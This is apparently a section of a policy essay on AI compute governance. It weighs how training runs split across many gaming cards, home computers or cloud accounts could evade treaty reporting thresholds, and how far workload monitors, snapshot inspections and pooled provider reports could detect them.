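Workload classifiers help only with recognising training. Splitting a run doesn't make training much harder to recognise, because every computer still repeats forward passes, backward passes and updates. But a monitor on one card measures that card's power, temperature or current, which reveals almost nothing about a card in another town. Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all disguised training on several GPUs, but those GPUs were all in one machine.

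### How small each share can be

Suppose a group wants to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty bans training. Each member has a gaming card that sustains 40 trillion operations a second. This is less than half the speed of the slowest home computer in the estimate above, which assumed low-precision arithmetic. The work would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹³) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 289,000 device-days

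To finish in 90 days, the group would need about 3,200 cards running continuously. The real number would be higher, since developers could spread large runs over many small sites only at extra cost (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

The table compares each card's share with what a hobbyist might do on the same card.

| Cards sharing the run | Work per card | Running time per card | Similar amount of hobby training |
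|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 90 days | Two or three billion-parameter language models from scratch |
| 10,000 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 29 days | Slightly less than one such model |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.9 days | Fourteen five-hour fine-tuning sessions |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7 hours | One long evening of fine-tuning |

The lower rows are only calculations, and coordinating that many cards may be impractical. But even with 10,000 cards, any per-device limit low enough to catch the group would also catch a hobbyist training one small model, whose total computation is about an eightieth of the treaty's reporting threshold.

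Splitting training across more cards weakens the most useful remedy for false alarms, ignoring any computer with fewer than 500 flagged hours a month. In a group of 3,200, each card would run for 720 hours a month and exceed that limit, but in a group of 5,000, each would need only about 460 hours and fall below it. A limit of 150 hours would still spare someone who plays games for four hours a day, but a group of 16,000 cards would also stay below it.

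Splitting a run into sessions on one computer causes less trouble than splitting it across devices, provided the monitor keeps a running total of computation. The total is the same whether the owner trains for a week without stopping or for an hour at a time. However, it doesn't show whether ten sessions trained one model or ten different ones.

Shavit noticed a similar loophole in training records. An owner could report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random numbers generated from a short code, which inspectors can check. This suits a company that trains from scratch, but hobbyists who fine-tune a model nearly always start from one that somebody else trained, so it is ordinary for a session on a home computer to begin with a finished model.

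### Why using more chips doesn't hide a run

Spreading a run over more chips might seem to make it harder to find. Shavit proved that, under certain conditions, it doesn't. The proof concerns the inspection scheme in which chips take snapshots of a model at random moments and inspectors later check a random sample of chips. It uses these quantities:

- *H* is the work in the run, in FLOP.
- *a* is the work one chip does in a day.
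- *C* is the total number of chips the inspectors can choose from.
- *t* is the number of days each participating chip spends on the run.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.

The run needs *H* ÷ (*at*) chips, and each has a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*ft*) of taking at least one snapshot. The chance that a single inspection finds evidence is therefore:

*q* = *H* ÷ (*aCt*) × (1 − *e*^(−*ft*))

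If the owner halves *t*, the number of chips doubles. Each chip becomes less likely to hold a snapshot, but its chance falls by less than half, so *q* rises. Splitting the run changes neither the number of chip-days nor the expected number of snapshots. When a few chips do all the work, each collects several snapshots, although inspectors need only one. With more chips, fewer snapshots fall on a chip that already has one. This holds whether the chips run at the same time or one after another.

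Snapshots from before the run passes the legal limit can't prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time, so the formula counts only work done after that point. The table assumes that this work totals 10²⁴ FLOP, that gaming cards take a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors choose at random from 100 million home computers.

| Cards in the run | Days each card trains | Cards holding a snapshot | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
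|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 90 | 3,200 | 72,000 |
| 29,000 | 10 | 18,000 | 12,600 |
| 289,000 | 1 | 27,500 | 8,400 |

Splitting the run more finely makes it easier to find, but most of the theorem's conditions don't hold for home computers. Gaming cards don't take snapshots. Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to draw a fair sample, and nobody keeps one for gaming cards. Even if someone did, each of the 8,400 inspections would mean examining a private computer, which Shavit designed the scheme to avoid.

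The theorem also assumes that splitting a run doesn't change the total amount of work. In practice, splitting adds some work, which helps the verifier because the extra work produces extra snapshots.

Inspectors also have to trace a snapshot back to the whole training run. Shavit points out that they can't tell from part of a model whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the scheme requires owners to keep records of all their training, however small. A company can hand over those records, but someone who lent a gaming card to a shared project might never have had them, in which case inspectors who found a fragment of training on the card still wouldn't know the size of the run.

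The theorem is more useful in data centres. Shavit intended the scheme to cover runs that a developer splits between several sites or cloud companies. If several owners each contribute a few chips, inspectors have to sample from all the owners' chips as a single pool. This takes many more inspections, so it is probably practical only for the largest runs.

Similar reasoning applies to a workload classifier. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total hours of training, so monitors on all the devices together have just as many chances to flag it. A verifier who ignores every device with a small total loses most of those chances.

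### Splitting a run between cloud companies

A developer who rents chips could divide a training run among several accounts or companies, so that no provider handles enough of it to have to report it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after "structuring" in banking, which means breaking a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as an unsolved problem for workload classification.

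Heim and colleagues also listed evasion as an unsolved challenge for cloud companies that classify customers' workloads. A low reporting threshold would make it harder to split training across providers. If every provider had to report customers who used a tenth of the legal limit, a developer who stayed below the threshold everywhere would need more than ten providers to reach the limit.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect such a run by pooling their records:

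1. Each provider flags any workload that is large by at least one of three measures: total operations, operations per second, or the speed of the connections between machines. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest flagging workloads from 10²⁴.
2. The provider reports flagged workloads to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. The provider has already checked the customer's identity.
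3. The central body adds up the customer's workloads that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. Inspectors investigate if a total exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

The time allowance in the last step reflects the method's purpose. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new frontier model within about 18 months. They would count a delay of three years or more as success, because other models would have overtaken the delayed one by then. This standard is sensible for monitoring the frontier, but it is less reassuring if a fixed amount of training is dangerous whenever it happens, as the draft treaty supposes.

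Seferis and Fist argue for their proposal but did not test it on real cloud records, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They reason that a customer can disguise a workload by adding fake activity but can't reduce the computation that training needs, so a large enough workload always gets flagged. They accept that the method also flags large chatbots and weather simulations, because only a few companies can afford workloads of that size.

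Rahman and Tajdari are more pessimistic, writing that this defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training from their own provider. This claim seems too strong for a method that flags workloads by size, since a disguised run would still be large. But without a good classifier, inspectors would have to investigate every large customer, so the classifier largely determines what the scheme costs.

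The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is weaker. It may be true of companies able to host a whole frontier run, but a developer who splits the run needs only enough capacity for each piece. Many smaller companies have that much, so they would have to join the scheme too. The method also adds up workloads separately for each customer, so it relies on identity checks that can expose a front company.

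Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes a similar case for a government programme to share information between cloud companies.

### What the pieces still exchange

Machines that split a training run have to exchange updates, which a verifier can use to link them. In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends an update at every step that is about as large as the model itself, or 144 gigabytes for a model with 72 billion 2-byte parameters.

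Newer methods let each machine train alone for many steps before it shares anything. Seferis and Fist described early experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, using four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. They doubted that this would work at frontier scale. Even if it did, they expected the remaining traffic to be large and regular enough to notice. They also argued that ordinary training doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world, so a workload that looks like training but keeps exchanging data with the outside is suspicious in itself.

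A public decentralised run, which trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B in 2026, has since gone well beyond those early experiments. According to Rahman, the machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and the developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. At that compression, a full update would take up about 1 gigabyte if the original used 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 gigabytes if it used 4.

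Covenant-72B is evidence that decentralised training can work for more than small models, though it is still far from the frontier. It also supports the expectation that each part of a split training run leaves detectable signs. A cloud company could notice a machine that trains almost constantly and sends a gigabyte or two at regular intervals. A single transfer of that size would not stand out, because backups and video can be just as large.

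Compression also weakens the limit that Scher and Thiergart favoured on the speed of connections between groups of chips. If developers can shrink the updates more than a hundredfold, the limit has to be much lower to have the same effect, and a limit that low may slow chatbots running on the same chips.

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the pieces of a training run could proceed almost independently, with very little communication between them. In that case, they think providers might need evidence from security features in the chips.

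### Linking reports from home computers

As it stands, the cloud method wouldn't cover home computers. A provider would flag a workload at 10²⁴ FLOP, and each card in the 3,200-card example does about a three-thousandth of that. A verifier would have to collect reports from monitors on individual computers and look for machines that train at the same times, repeatedly exchange data with each other, or share accounts.

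Matching times are weak evidence because people tend to use their computers in the evening. Each check of 100 million home computers would produce about 3 million false flags, so the 3,200 cards in the shared run would account for roughly one flag in a thousand. Most of the other flagged computers would be active at similar hours.

Comparing the flagged computers with one another multiplies the opportunities for error. Three million computers form about 4.5 trillion pairs. If the verifier looked for similar patterns of activity and wrongly linked only one pair in a million, it would still make 4.5 million false links.

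Data exchange is more informative, especially if many flagged computers keep contacting the same server. But an online game can produce the same pattern if it trains a neural network for lighting, because the players' graphics cards are then training while their computers exchange data with the game's server.

Google's older keyboard system would have matched on all three counts, because its phones trained while charging, sent updates to one company's servers, and ran the same app. A method for finding split training runs should find this one, since the phones were training a model together. The verifier would then have to add up the phones' work to estimate the size of the whole run, and would find that it was tiny. Pooled reports help here because they let a verifier apply a size limit to a group of devices instead of to each one.

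Shared accounts would be the clearest link between devices or sessions, but also the easiest for a secretive group to avoid. A project that openly recruits volunteers can be identified without monitoring.

Pooling the reports would also create a central record of when each household uses its computer and which servers it contacts. Such a record would be much more intrusive than a monitor that keeps its readings on the device. Cloud companies already hold comparable records about their customers for billing and maintenance, but no one holds them for every household.

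### Where the proposals draw the line

Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of AI chips because a rule about tens of chips would require a verifier to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy. By their figures, 100 such cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s.

The paper's definition of a large cluster can include chips in many places, but only if a single entity controls them. It would cover a company with thousands of gaming cards in rented buildings, but might not cover thousands of households that each lend a card to a shared project, even if both performed the same amount of training.

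Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres if several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each can train one model together. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden buildings. Baker and colleagues also expect decentralised training to make site inspections less effective, but they think chip tracking and whistleblowers could still expose a run split among small clusters.

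Tracking is far less promising for gaming cards, which shops sell by the million. Whistleblowers might be more useful, since a secret run on 3,200 home computers would need thousands of owners to keep quiet. If someone had hijacked the computers instead, the owners would have good reason to welcome monitoring.
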